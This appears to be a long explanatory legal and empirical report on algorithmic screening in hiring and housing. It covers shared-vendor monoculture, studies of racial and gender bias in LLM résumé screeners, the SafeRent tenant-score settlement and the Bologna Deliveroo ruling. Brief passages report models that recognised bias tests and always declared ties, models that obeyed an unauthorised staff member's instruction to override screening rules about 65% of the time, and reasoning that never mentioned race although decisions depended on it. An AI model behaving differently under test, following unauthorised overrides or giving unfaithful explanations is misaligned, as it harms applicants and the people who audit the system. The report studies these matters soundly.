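Hedden and Raghavan answer that sharing an algorithm changes who goes without a job, not how many people do. Their example of three candidates and two firms also shows that, with separate rankings, the result can depend on which firm hires first. Suppose Firm 1 ranks the candidates A, B, C, and Firm 2 ranks them A, C, B. If Firm 1 hires first, it takes A and Firm 2 takes C, leaving B without a job. If Firm 2 hires first, it takes A and Firm 1 takes B, leaving C without a job. With a shared ranking, the candidate ranked last goes without a job whichever firm hires first.

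Hedden and Raghavan see an advantage in this, because investigators who suspect discrimination can trace every result to one ranking. With separate algorithms, they must disentangle several rankings and the order in which firms hired. The pymetrics study partly supports them, since the researchers could compare hundreds of models on the same people. But this vendor had 555 models to check, and although it had held the records for years, its published analysis missed the disparities because it pooled the records. A shared vendor makes checking easier only if someone has access to the data and divides it sensibly.

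The two also question whether a shared algorithm would leave the same people jobless year after year. Suppose Firm 1 ranks the candidates A, B, C and Firm 2 ranks them C, B, A. The firms hire A and C, and B gets no job. The next year both firms reverse their rankings, so Firm 1 hires C, Firm 2 hires A, and B again gets no job. Under a shared algorithm, reversing the ranking would have moved the person at the bottom to the top.

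That shows variety does not guarantee turnover, but a shared algorithm produces turnover only if its ranking changes. Hedden and Raghavan expect a decent algorithm to account for new qualifications and recent performance. Pymetrics reused the same game results for almost a year, which is longer than many people can afford to look for work. Someone who took a course after an early rejection would have received the same score from the same model during that time.

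The pymetrics records do not settle the main disagreement, because Creel and Hellman are concerned with opportunities and Hedden and Raghavan with jobs. The records show that people who applied for several positions through one vendor had fewer separate chances than they might have expected. They contain no evidence that the vendor's clients hired fewer people or that anyone stayed unemployed as a result. Someone who failed the screening for ten positions may have soon found work with an employer that did not use pymetrics.

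How long each person is out of work matters even if the total number of jobless people stays the same. Long unemployment can use up people's savings, damage their health and make employers less willing to hire them. A system that concentrates rejection on a few people could therefore do more harm than one that spreads it out. Researchers would have to link vendors' scores to later employment records to find out whether this happens.

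### Whether employers lose out too

A shared model might be worth its costs if it led to better hiring. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, show that it can instead lower the average quality of the people hired, even when it is more accurate than any one firm's own judgement. (Raghavan is also one of the two authors who defend shared algorithms.)

In their model, two firms hire one person each, in random order. Each can rank the candidates itself or use a shared algorithm that makes fewer mistakes. If both use the algorithm, the firm that hires second takes the runner-up from the same list, whose errors have already affected the first choice. If the second firm makes its own ranking, it has an independent chance to notice someone the first firm missed.

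Suppose the correct order of three candidates, from best to worst, is A, B, C, and a ranking is half as likely for each pair it puts in the wrong order. A single shared ranking places A last 14.3% of the time, leaving the best candidate without a job. With two independent rankings of the same accuracy, A is left without a job 11.6% of the time. A shared algorithm that is only slightly more accurate will not offset this difference.

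Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that, under two fairly natural conditions, there is always some algorithm accurate enough that each firm prefers to use it whatever the other does, even though both firms would do better if they both relied on their own judgement. One condition is that when two independent rankings disagree about the best candidate, either ranking's first choice is better on average than its second. The other is that a firm hiring second does better when its competitor has chosen less accurately.

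*Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) derives a bound on the loss and concludes that, in the markets it models, shared algorithms do not seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare. Hedden and Raghavan add that human interviewers are not truly independent either, since many overrate attractive people and underrate those with foreign accents. A vendor could also combine many separate assessments into one score and get most of the benefit of variety, though collecting them might be too expensive.

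They take the worry that a shared algorithm may stop learning more seriously. If it always favours familiar kinds of candidate, employers will never discover whether it was wrong about the others. They cite a study of a Fortune 500 company in which an algorithm gave extra credit to candidates whose performance was harder to predict. Because it had less information about minority candidates, it chose a more diverse group. An employer that cares about both quality and adverse impact might want such a model. If the developer could show that it predicted performance equally well, it could also be a less discriminatory alternative under Title VII.

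### Claims the data could support

The per-position results are the part of the pymetrics study closest to an existing legal claim. If US law covered the job, a Black applicant for one of the 82 positions could use the gap as evidence in a disparate impact claim against the employer. The study has no evidence on whether the model was job related or whether pymetrics could have built a less discriminatory one at similar cost, which are the later steps of such a case.

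Applicants to different employers that used the same one of the 42 shared models could argue that they took the same test, which would be much harder to dispute than in *Mobley*. They would still have to show that the vendor is legally responsible, or sue each employer separately. As in *Mobley*, the argument is weaker where each company had its own model.

US discrimination law has no claim for systemic rejection on its own. The roughly 21 people who failed at all ten positions could not win by proving that this was extremely unlikely by chance. They would have to connect the rejections to a protected trait, such as a disability. Bommasani and colleagues accept that agencies often lack authority to investigate systemic rejection. They measured it for applicants as a whole, not for each racial group.

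A person can also face discrimination without systemic rejection. Most applicants dealt with pymetrics only once, so they cannot have suffered systemic rejection in the study's sense, but a biased model may still have kept them from getting a job. Discrimination law can help them if they can prove their case. Creel and Hellman's argument is a reason to change the law to help people whom many employers reject for reasons unrelated to a protected trait.

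## Language models that screen résumés: whether one base model gives one bias

Pymetrics built its models for particular jobs, using the game results of people already doing those jobs. Many newer products instead send each résumé to a general language model, the kind of software behind ChatGPT, with written instructions called a prompt. The vendor or employer writes the prompt, while a company such as OpenAI, Google or Anthropic often supplies the base model. Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, suspect that many smaller companies and public agencies use these models without adapting them, though reliable figures are hard to find.

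Experiments since 2025 give little support for the idea that a base model has the same bias wherever employers use it. The same model can treat two groups almost equally under one prompt and quite differently under another, and a newer model may be biased in the opposite direction from an older one. If a model did mark down Black applicants wherever it was used, people whom hundreds of employers had rejected might share one complaint.

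### The paired test

Researchers measure a model's reaction to race or sex with paired résumés, a method they borrowed from field experiments on human employers. The two résumés are identical except for a name or another signal of race or sex. If the model accepts one and rejects the other, the cause must be the signal or random variation.

Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, ran this test on 14 models. They took 6,006 real advertisements for entry-level American jobs and invented four pairs of applicants for each, with a distinctively Black name and a distinctively White name in every pair. The prompt told the model to act as a hiring manager and answer yes or no to a phone interview. Pairs that get the same answer reveal no preference, so the calculation depends on the others:

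gap = (b − c) ÷ n

z = (|b − c| − 1) ÷ √(b + c)

Here n is the number of pairs, b is the number in which only the White name got a yes, and c is the number in which only the Black name did. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023, n was 24,024, b was 953 and c was 443. The gap is 2.1 percentage points, or 13.6 standard deviations. It is about as large as the gap Kline, Rose and Walters found among human employers.

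The 13 later models either showed no significant gap or favoured Black names, by up to 3 points. Most of them favoured women, by up to 5.8 points, whereas GPT-3.5 Turbo had favoured men. Title VII protects White and male applicants too, so these reversed gaps create a legal risk.

A gap of 2.1 percentage points gives an impact ratio of 0.96 if the model accepts 50% of White applicants, but 0.58 if it accepts 5%.

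A paired test also misses much of what disparate impact law covers. Real applicants differ in more than their names. A model that ignores names but penalises career breaks would pass the test and still reject more women. Chen and Xiao (2026), in *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening*, found that models' decisions were unstable when the same qualifications appeared in different wording or layout. If one group tends to write résumés in a style that a model scores poorly, the disparity will appear only in the results of real applicants.

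A paired test can show that a model responds to race even though nobody at the vendor or employer intended it to. The applicants may then have to rely on a disparate impact claim, as with any other learned model.

### Realistic details can bring out a gap

Earlier experiments suggested that simply telling a model not to discriminate was enough to remove most bias. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, tested whether this still worked when the prompt looked more like one an employer would use. They changed the names on 111 real information technology résumés and asked commercial and open models whether to interview each candidate. Every prompt included one of four anti-bias instructions.

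With a bare prompt, the racial gap in interview rates was about 2 percentage points or less. When the prompt also included a company's name, location and description of its culture, taken from Meta's careers page, the gap for Mistral Small, an open model, rose to 11 points in favour of Black candidates. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash showed gaps of 6 to 9 points in the same direction. Deleting Meta's language about diversity made little difference.

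The effects of other changes would be hard to predict. When the commercial models had to write out their reasoning before answering, the gap disappeared, but it came back when the prompt also told them to accept only the top 10% of candidates. The written reasoning never mentioned race or sex, even for 63 résumés on which Claude 4 Sonnet's decision changed with the demographic signal. An employer therefore cannot rule out bias by reading a model's explanations.

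The wording of a job advertisement can also change whether models favour men or women. Kitahara and Yamaguchi (2026), in *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs*, asked six small open models to rate from 1 to 10 how well a job suited a candidate, and stated the candidate's race or sex outright. Advertisements with words such as "competitive" produced average scores of 6.72 for women and 6.85 for men, while those with words such as "collaborative" produced 7.53 for women and 7.11 for men.

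In Kitahara and Yamaguchi's study, when an advertisement stressed "cultural fit" instead of equal opportunity, the average score fell by 2.2 points for Black candidates and by 1 point for White candidates. They call this a penalty on non-White candidates, but White candidates had the lowest average under both kinds of advertisement. Black candidates' lead over White candidates shrank from 1.29 points to 0.09.

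### Why studies disagree about the direction

In 2024 Wilson and Caliskan found that models favoured White-associated names in 85% of cases (cited in *BiasLab*, 2026). Results from newer studies are mixed. Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026), in *Before a Human Reads the Name*, gave five mostly older models male and female versions of 2,484 résumés, and every model estimated higher salaries for the male versions. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, sent 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and medical triage to five more recent models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. None of their 36 planned demographic comparisons was significant after they corrected for the number of tests.

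| Study | Signal of race or sex | The model's task | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | Name | Accept or reject one applicant | White names ahead in the 2023 model; Black names ahead or no clear gap in later ones |
| Karvonen and Marks | Name or college | Accept or reject one applicant, given details of the employer | Black and female candidates ahead by up to 12 points |
| Castleman and colleagues | Name, award or membership | Choose between two equally qualified applicants | White men generally behind, but GPT-5 almost even |
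| Vohra and Ravikiran | Name | Rate, accept or rank applicants | No significant gap |
| Keita and colleagues | Name, title, pronouns and descriptive words | Estimate a salary | Men ahead by about 1% to 3% |

Some of the disagreement comes from the signals used for race and gender. In the salary study, the male résumés also used words such as "decisive" and the female ones words such as "empathetic". When Keita and colleagues gave both versions the same descriptive words, the male name, title and pronouns still raised the salary estimate in three of four models acting as an ordinary recruiter, but in only one of four acting as a senior expert. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026) compared several kinds of signal. A test that used only one kind disagreed with the majority about the direction of a gap 32% of the time for race and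 23% for gender.

The form of the decision also matters, because a forced choice magnifies small preferences. Suppose a model's scores have a standard deviation of 10 points and it adds 0.1 points for a woman's name. If the employer accepts everyone above the average score, the name raises a woman's chance of acceptance by only about 0.4 percentage points. If the model must choose between a man and a woman with identical qualifications, the extra 0.1 points could make it choose the woman every time. Castleman and colleagues, and Vohra and Ravikiran, both made comparisons in which a model could decline to choose or declare a tie, which avoids this problem.

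Models may also behave differently when a test is obvious. When Vohra and Ravikiran showed models the same application under four names, the models always declared a tie, and 89% of the time they described the exercise as a bias test without any hint that it was one. But they also declared ties between applications that differed only in a hobby or neighbourhood, so the ties do not prove that the models were hiding a preference. The main evidence comes from a disguised version in which candidates of different races also had different qualifications, and it showed no significant racial gap either.

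That result does not refute Karvonen and Marks, because the disguised test used minimal prompts without the company descriptions that had brought out gaps in 2025. The newer models may be fairer, or the test may have lacked the details that expose their bias. Running them with realistic prompts from several employers would help show which explanation is right.

### Why different vendors may make the same mistakes

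An employer that wants an independent assessment may buy from a different vendor than its competitors. The assessment will be less independent if both vendors use the same base model, and even different base models make similar errors. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) used thousands of multiple-choice questions to measure how often two models that both answered a question wrongly picked the same wrong answer. Among 71 models, this happened 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. Among 349 models answering harder questions with more options, it happened 42% of the time, compared with 13% at random.

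Two models made more of the same mistakes if they came from the same company, had the same architecture or were similar in size. More accurate models also shared more mistakes, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures. If employers all buy the most accurate model they can find, their decisions may therefore become more alike.

The researchers also had 20 models score 1,800 résumé-job pairs, and rated 450 of these pairs by hand. They treated the difference between a model's score and the human rating as the model's error. For two models of average accuracy from different companies, these errors correlated at about 0.65.

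That figure probably overstates how similar the models are, because every comparison uses the same human ratings. Suppose the human rating and each model's score equal the candidate's true suitability plus an independent error of the same typical size. The differences between each model's scores and the human ratings will still have a correlation of 0.5 across models, because they all include the human error. The multiple-choice results are stronger evidence because they do not depend on subjective ratings.

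Kim and colleagues also simulated employers that each interview the top quarter of applicants for the same job. If 20 employers chose at random, only 0.3% of applicants would get no interviews. When each employer used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none. If all 20 used the same model and prompt, the figure would be 75%, because the same quarter would get every interview. Using different models therefore leaves far fewer applicants without interviews, but applicants still don't get 20 independent chances. Some of those who get no interviews may be unsuited to the job.

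If two employers use different models that make similar mistakes and happen to reject the same people, each employer still has its own practice, and the applicants must challenge each one. The study also measured errors in general, not gaps between racial groups, so it does not show that different models share a racial bias.

### Which practice an applicant would challenge

The base model alone is a poor choice for the practice to challenge under Title VII, because it rejects nobody until someone writes a prompt, supplies a résumé and decides how to use the answer. But the vendor's prompt also has no effect without a model.

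It is better to define the practice as the product as the employer configured it. *Can AI Judge You?* (Roy, Majumdar and Deb, 2026) argues that a test of readiness should cover this whole system, including the prompt, the form of the answer and the rules for using it. The argument is about auditing, not law, but the paper's results show why these details matter. When four models were given pairs of résumés in which one candidate was clearly stronger, two of them picked that candidate less than half the time if the stronger résumé came first. The order in which a system lists applicants is therefore part of the practice.

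An employer may argue that the claimant must show whether the model or the prompt caused the harm. In Karvonen and Marks's experiments, the effect depended on both. The same model showed almost no gap under a different prompt, and the same company description produced gaps of different sizes in different models. When this happens, claimants have a good argument under the 1991 exception for elements that cannot be separated for analysis.

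It is harder to decide who is responsible for the practice than to identify it. Under the reasoning in *Mobley*, a vendor that builds a hiring product on a base model may be the employer's agent if the product takes part in selecting people. The base model's supplier looks more like the maker of a spreadsheet, because it sells a general tool and may not know about the hiring decision. But a claimant could argue that the supplier also takes part, because a language model's judgements depend on how the supplier trained it, whereas a spreadsheet only applies the employer's rule.

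### When prompts differ

The claim that applicants faced a single policy is usually strongest when they applied for the same vacancy. If the employer uses the same prompt for all of them, they have taken the same test, even if the prompt is badly written. The claim is weaker across several vacancies, because the job advertisement changes, and weaker still when brought against a vendor on behalf of many employers' applicants, because company descriptions and selection rules change too. Workday has made a similar argument, that its customers configure its features differently.

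Not every difference in wording matters, though. Castleman and colleagues got similar results from three versions of their prompts, and Vohra and Ravikiran found that rewording their instructions barely changed the racial gap. A court should therefore ask for evidence that employers' prompts change the disparity. An expert can test this by running the same paired résumés through each employer's settings. If the gap is about 5 points everywhere, the differences in wording don't prevent a common answer. If it ranges from 5 points in favour of one group to 5 points in favour of the other, the applicants have little in common beyond being screened with the same vendor's product.

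Some employers have no common prompt. If each recruiter pastes résumés into a chatbot and asks a different question, applicants do not all face the same test, even if the recruiters all use the same base model. The company has then given its recruiters the kind of discretion that prevented class certification in *Wal-Mart v. Dukes*.

The prompt can also be evidence of intent. In *HireWatch*, Nghiem, Kostylew and Kolt (2026) asked 18 models to choose 25 interview questions from a list of 200, of which 50 were unlawful. When the models were given only a job title or description, unlawful questions made up at most 6.6% of any model's selections. When the researchers added a memo saying that the company's insurer required candidates with no pre-existing medical conditions, the unlawful share reached 41.7% for GPT-4o mini, but only 2.9% for the newer GPT-5.4 mini. An employer that put such a memo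 in its prompt would be recording an unlawful purpose in writing, much as iTutorGroup allegedly did in its code. Applicants would have a stronger case against that employer, though not necessarily against the vendor's other customers.

Individual exceptions can make an otherwise uniform system treat people differently. Roy and colleagues tested what happened when an unauthorised member of staff told a model to shortlist or reject someone regardless of the rules. The models complied about 65% of the time without safeguards, and about 1% of the time with the best arrangement of permissions and formatting. Such exceptions are separate decisions, like a recruiter's override, and a company that wants to defend its system should keep a record of them.

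### When the model changes

Updating the base model can change how a tool screens résumés even if the prompt stays the same. In the study by Gao and colleagues, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo had a gap of 2.1 points in favour of White names, GPT-4o mini had a gap of 0.6 points in favour of Black names, and GPT-5.4 mini had no significant gap. These are separate models, not updates to one, but a vendor could easily have moved from each to the next. *AutoScreen-FW* (2026) reports that three other OpenAI models, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and o3, reached different final judgements on 39% of résumés.

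Changing models can also alter who passes a fixed cutoff. Roy and colleagues looked for the cutoff score, out of 100, that best matched each model's own yes-or-no decisions. It was 53 for one model and 73 for two others. An employer that switched between these models and kept a cutoff of 60 could become much stricter or more lenient without meaning to.

Combining results from before and after a model update can hide two disparities. Suppose 10,000 Black and 10,000 White applicants apply under each version. The old version accepts 50% of the White applicants and 47% of the Black applicants, and the new version reverses those rates. Each gap is 4.2 standard deviations, but the two groups' combined rates are identical. Each group would have a claim only for the period when its acceptance rate was lower.

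The natural solution is a separate class or subclass for each version. This works only if the vendor recorded which version scored each application, along with the full prompt and the result. If the provider has withdrawn the old version, an expert can't rerun it, and those records may be the only evidence left. A claimant could instead describe the policy as always using the vendor's latest model, but that does little to explain why any particular person was rejected.

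A vendor that emphasises these differences to defeat class certification may make its customers' hiring tests harder to defend. Under *Albemarle*, evidence that one test predicts job performance does not automatically support another. If each version or prompt is a different test, an employer will find it harder to defend all of them with one validation study.

### When the same résumé gets different answers

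Many systems have a "temperature" setting that controls how much randomness goes into a language model's answers. Vohra and Ravikiran point out that setting it to zero reduces the variation but does not always remove it. Unlike the pymetrics models, a language model may therefore reject a résumé and later accept the same one.

A single pair of résumés is weak evidence of bias. If a borderline candidate has a 50% chance of acceptance under either of two names, the two versions will get different answers half the time, even though the name has no effect. Roy and colleagues found no significant overall difference between Indian surnames associated with disadvantaged castes and other surnames. Yet one model scored the same résumé 55 under the name Pooja Nadar and 78 under Pooja Duraisamy. An investigator who saw only that pair might have concluded that the model was biased by caste.

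Repeating the test separates the effect of the name from chance, but it can take many runs. For a borderline candidate, a 10-percentage-point difference in the chance of acceptance becomes statistically significant at about 190 runs of each version. The woman who exposed iTutorGroup's alleged age limit needed only two applications because, according to the complaint, the limit was a fixed rule.

Names can also make results less stable without consistently hurting any group. In *Bias in the Tails*, Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026) had four models write nearly a million summaries of résumés under different names, and ran each request twice to measure ordinary variation. Changing the name altered the models' assessments of candidates slightly more than repeating the request did. In a simulated hiring process, these differences changed decisions in both directions, without consistently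 favoring one group. Such a system would have no disparate impact if the effects balanced out. An applicant might still show, over many runs, that a different name would have changed the result, and *Cooper* leaves open an individual claim without a pattern of discrimination. But the applicant would still face the problem of proving intent.

Randomness weakens a class claim much less. If a model gives every man a 60% chance of acceptance and every woman a 45% chance, it applies one policy to all of them, even though nobody can predict a particular result. With thousands of applicants, luck largely averages out and the gap remains. Whether the model gives women worse odds is a question common to the class, although it may be impossible to work out which women would have been accepted under fair odds. A court might have to divide any compensation according to each woman's lost chance, and an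 employer would probably cite *Dukes* and object that this is another "Trial by Formula".

Randomness is also a weak defence on the merits. An inconsistent score cannot predict job performance well, because part of it is noise. If scores from two runs on the same applicants correlate at 0.49, the scores from either run cannot be expected to correlate with performance above 0.7, however well the model judges people on average. An employer that stresses how much its model's answers vary therefore weakens its own evidence of business necessity.

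## SafeRent and Deliveroo: scoring systems challenged in housing and delivery work

Landlords and delivery companies also use scores to decide who gets a home or a shift. Tenants in Massachusetts challenged a score that one vendor sold to many landlords. They used credit statistics to argue that it harmed Black and Hispanic applicants, and they obtained a settlement. Trade unions in Bologna challenged a ranking that one company used for its couriers, and won a judgment without offering any group statistics.

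### A tenant score that ignored housing vouchers

Mary Louis, a 54-year-old Black woman, applied to rent an apartment in a complex managed by Metropolitan. She had a housing voucher, a public subsidy for people on low incomes paid directly to the landlord, which covered about 69% of her rent. Metropolitan turned her down because of her SafeRent Score. When she offered references, the company replied that it did not accept appeals and could not override the screening. She rented elsewhere, paying $200 a month more, according to the complaint summarised in the US District Court for the District of Massachusetts' *Memorandum and Order on Defendants' Motions to Dismiss* (2023).

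The score ran from 200 to 800 and combined credit history, bankruptcies, overdue accounts, payment record and evictions. Each landlord chose a minimum score, and SafeRent recommended accepting the applicant, accepting with conditions, or declining. Landlords could not change the formula and did not know how each factor was weighted. The formula left out vouchers, although a voucher guarantees the landlord part of the rent.

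In May 2022 Louis, another Black voucher holder named Monica Douglas, and a community organisation sued SafeRent. Louis also sued Metropolitan. The plaintiffs alleged a disparate impact by race under the Fair Housing Act and Massachusetts law, and discrimination against voucher holders, whom Massachusetts law protects but the federal statute does not list.

### Whether housing law covers a screening company

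SafeRent argued that the Fair Housing Act did not apply to it because landlords make the housing decisions. Judge Angel Kelley rejected this argument in July 2023. The statute makes it unlawful to refuse to rent or "otherwise make unavailable" a home because of race. Kelley read those words as describing a result, not a type of defendant. If the complaint was accurate, SafeRent largely controlled the result, because it alone decided how to calculate the score and landlords relied on that score. According to the US Department of Justice's *Louis et al. v. SafeRent et al. (D. Mass.)*, the department had also argued that the statute covers screening companies.

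This is a more direct way to bring a claim against the vendor than in *Mobley*, where the judge had to treat Workday as the employers' agent. But a housing claim still depends on what customers do with the score. Douglas's landlord also rejected her after a SafeRent screening but accepted her on appeal, so the score was not final for that landlord.

Six days before Kelley's ruling, SafeRent won on the housing claims in a trial under its former name, CoreLogic. In *Connecticut Fair Housing Ctr et al v. CoreLogic Rental Property Solutions, LLC* (2023), a federal district judge in Connecticut found that the plaintiffs had not proved that CoreLogic denied anyone housing or made it unavailable, though one plaintiff won $4,000 under a credit-reporting law. Kelley distinguished the case because it concerned a different screening service, and because the Connecticut judge had heard the evidence while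 she had to assume that the complaint was true. A tenant can therefore survive a motion to dismiss by plausibly alleging that the score decides who gets the apartment, but must prove it at trial.

### Credit statistics in place of rejection statistics

The complaint had no figures on whom the SafeRent Score had rejected. It relied on credit data from October 2021, which appear in the first two columns of figures below. The other two show what would happen if a landlord refused everyone with subprime credit and accepted everyone else:

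| Group | Median credit score | Share with subprime credit | Acceptance rate under this rule | Ratio to the White rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 612 | 45.1% | 54.9% | 0.67 |
| Hispanic | 661 | 31.5% | 68.5% | 0.84 |
| White | 725 | 18.3% | 81.7% | 1.00 |

SafeRent's formula was more complicated than this rule, and the company objected that credit history was only one part of it. Metropolitan objected that the figures described consumers in general, not applicants for its apartments.

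Kelley thought the figures were enough for a complaint. If a low credit score makes rejection more likely, and Black and Hispanic people more often have low credit scores, a disparity in rejections can be expected. Most of the other factors, such as bankruptcies and overdue accounts, also reflect a person's finances. She did not require the plaintiffs to state the weight of each factor, because SafeRent kept the weights secret.

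Metropolitan's objection would have been harder to answer at trial. As in *Hazelwood*, the result depends on the comparison pool, and the plaintiffs sought to represent only Black and Hispanic people with vouchers. Everyone with a voucher has a low income, and people with low incomes often have low credit scores whatever their race, so the racial gap among voucher holders could be smaller than the gap among all consumers. To measure it, an expert would need SafeRent's scores for voucher holders of each race.

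The plaintiffs had a stronger argument that the score did not serve a landlord's legitimate needs. Cohen Milstein (2024), the law firm that represented them, says vouchers pay on average more than 73% of the rent. At that average, a tenant in a $2,000 apartment would owe less than $540 a month, but a formula that ignores the voucher scores the tenant as if they owed the full $2,000.

### The causation standard in Inclusive Communities

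SafeRent and Metropolitan relied on the US Supreme Court's *Texas Department of Housing and Community Affairs v. Inclusive Communities Project* (2015). A non-profit organisation in Dallas had accused the state's housing department of reinforcing segregation through its distribution of tax credits for low-income housing. The department approved credits for 49.7% of the proposed units in areas where fewer than 10% of residents were white, but only 37.4% in areas where at least 90% were white. (Both figures exclude housing for the elderly.)

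The Supreme Court held by five votes to four that the Fair Housing Act allows disparate impact claims. But it imposed a "robust causality requirement", under which a claimant must identify a policy of the defendant's that caused the disparity, and a racial imbalance alone is not enough. The Court doubted that a developer's choice of one building site would qualify, because a "one-time decision may not be a policy at all". It also said the Dallas claim should fail if federal law had left the department too little discretion to cause the pattern. The housing regulations then in force gave the two sides much the same burdens of proof as Title VII does.

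A scoring formula easily counts as a policy in this sense because the vendor applies it to one applicant after another. Causation is harder to establish because SafeRent did not create the racial gap in credit, and the Supreme Court wanted to protect defendants from liability for disparities "they did not create". Kelley answered that SafeRent and Metropolitan had chosen to rely on that gap.

Her answer is persuasive. In *Griggs*, Duke Power did not create the gap in high school graduation either, but its diploma requirement turned that gap into a difference in who could get the better jobs. Likewise, the tenants had to show that the score caused a disparity in rejections, not the disparity in credit.

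By trial, the applicants would have needed more than a prediction. SafeRent could have argued that the landlords' minimum scores caused the rejections, since an applicant with a score of 480 would fail a minimum of 500 but pass one of 450. The parties' *Class Action Settlement Agreement and Release* (2024) also describes the score as the product of "one of several proprietary scoring models", so the applicants may not all have been scored with the same formula. Workday has used similar differences to oppose a class action. SafeRent settled, so Kelley did not have to decide whether such differences would have defeated the class action in this case.

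### What the 2024 settlement changed

SafeRent agreed to pay $1.175 million into a fund for the tenants and administrative costs, and up to $1.1 million for the tenants' lawyers. It also agreed that for five years its reports would not include a SafeRent Score, or a recommendation based on a tenant score, in certain cases, including when an applicant uses a voucher. Landlords who want a score must certify that the applicant has no voucher, according to Bloomberg Law's *SafeRent's $2.3 Million Deal in AI Screening Tool Suit Approved* (2024). If SafeRent develops a new score, a third party acceptable to the plaintiffs must validate it, as Fortune (2024) reported.

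Only people with vouchers who had lost housing in Massachusetts because of their score could claim money. A Black applicant without a voucher received nothing, even though the complaint's credit statistics described Black consumers in general.

SafeRent's records also show the problem of missing data on race. The company agreed to supply names, contact details and social security numbers so that an administrator could find the applicants, but the list did not include race. People who claimed as members of the race-based class had to declare on the form that they were Black or Hispanic. These declarations are adequate for distributing money, but they could not be used to measure a disparity, because applicants whom landlords accepted had no reason to fill in the form.

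Cohen Milstein called the restrictions "precedent-setting". They may influence other companies, but a settlement does not decide questions of law. SafeRent denied wrongdoing, and the *Final Approval Order* (2024) of the US District Court for the District of Massachusetts states that the settlement is not evidence of liability or proof that a court could certify a class in contested litigation. Future claimants can cite Kelley's 2023 ruling, but it is one trial judge's assessment of a complaint, and other courts do not have to follow it.

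### How Deliveroo ranked its riders

The Italian case did end in a judgment. Three local unions sued Deliveroo's Italian company in December 2019 over the way riders booked shifts. The Tribunale di Bologna's *Ordinanza* of 31 December 2020 describes the system in detail. Every Monday the company opened the following week's calendar in three stages, and riders with better statistics could book earlier. One rider, Antonio Prisco, had been in all three groups and estimated how many hours he could book in each:

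| Calendar opened | Riders admitted | Hours Prisco could book |
|---|---|---|
| 11:00 | The top 15% | As many as 40 |
| 15:00 | The next 25% | 13 to 17 |
| 17:00 | Everyone else | One or two |

A rider's place depended on two measures, reliability and participation. Reliability fell when a rider booked a session and did not log in within its first 15 minutes. Participation was how often the rider was available between eight and ten on Friday, Saturday and Sunday evenings. Neither measure took account of why a rider missed a session, so a rider who was ill or on strike lost as much reliability as one who had no good reason.

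The judge, Chiara Zompì, ruled against Deliveroo's booking system, but some accounts name the wrong algorithm. The title of Fondazione Marco Biagi's *Italy, Order of the Court of Bologna* calls "Frank" discriminatory, although Deliveroo told the court that Frank assigned orders to riders and had nothing to do with the booking statistics.

### Indirect discrimination without group statistics

Zompì found indirect discrimination, the closest European equivalent of disparate impact. Under the Italian statute, which implements a European Union directive, this occurs when an apparently neutral rule or practice *can* put people with a protected characteristic at a particular disadvantage. The employer may justify the rule by proving that it serves a legitimate aim through appropriate and necessary means. Italy's highest court had already held that the protection for "personal convictions" covers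 union membership and activity.

The unions did not show how many strikers had dropped to a later booking time, and did not need to, because the harm followed from the rule itself. A rider who joins a strike during a booked session does not log in, and so loses reliability. Deliveroo replied that a striker could log in and deliver nothing, but the app accepted a login only from inside the delivery zone, so strikers would have had to turn up for work. They could also have cancelled in advance, but that would have let Deliveroo replace them and defeated the purpose of the strike.

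SafeRent's formula had no such direct connection with a protected trait. Nobody can tell from the words "credit history" that Black applicants will be rejected more often, so the tenants needed data to link credit with race. The Italian unions would probably have needed data too if they had argued that the ranking harmed women because women miss more shifts to look after children.

The lack of figures left the size of the harm uncertain. For example, a rider with an excellent record might miss one shift and still book at 11:00. Zompì considered a potential disadvantage sufficient, as the statute's wording suggests. A union official's testimony that riders were reluctant to strike for fear of losing future work also supported her conclusion. A US court, though, would normally expect evidence of the disparity before finding a disparate impact.

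Deliveroo had chosen to make exceptions for other absences: staff could restore a rider's statistics after a platform failure or an accident that stopped the rider working consecutive shifts. Zompì concluded that the company could take off its "blindfold" when it wanted to and had deliberately chosen not to for strikes and illness.

Zompì expressly chose indirect discrimination, which does not require proof of motive, rather than direct discrimination, the European counterpart of disparate treatment. *Discriminazioni algoritmiche e forme di discriminazione* (2021), an Italian law article that calls the order probably Europe's first on algorithmic discrimination, asks which of the two forms it involved. A deliberate choice might suggest direct discrimination, and the unions had also alleged that Deliveroo introduced the ranking around the time of the riders' first strikes. But as in *Feeney*,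 a party can know about a harm without intending it.

### The cost of not explaining the ranking

Once claimants in Italy present facts from which a court can presume discrimination, the defendant must prove that there was none. Those facts may include statistics, but they do not have to.

This rule hurt Deliveroo in a dispute about late cancellations. The company said that cancelling less than 24 hours before a session did not affect a rider's statistics, but it never explained how it calculated them. Zompì held that Deliveroo had to prove its claim because it had the information, and she found against it on the available evidence. Deliveroo had warned on its website that late cancellation could lower a rider's statistics, and Prisco testified that a late cancellation had cut his reliability from 86% to 81% and moved him into the last booking group.

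The company's secrecy about its model helped the claimants less in Massachusetts than in Bologna. Kelley excused the tenants from describing SafeRent's weights in their complaint, but they would still have had to prove a disparate impact at trial. In *Mobley*, too, gaps in the evidence about age and causation count against the applicants. The Bologna approach gives a company a strong reason to explain its model, because the company may lose the case if it leaves a ranking unexplained.

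Deliveroo also failed to justify the system. It argued that recording missed sessions was legitimate because the riders were self-employed, but Zompì found this too abstract and unsupported by evidence. She faulted the system because riders could not excuse an absence by proving a legally protected reason for it, though she did not object to rewarding riders who cancelled early.

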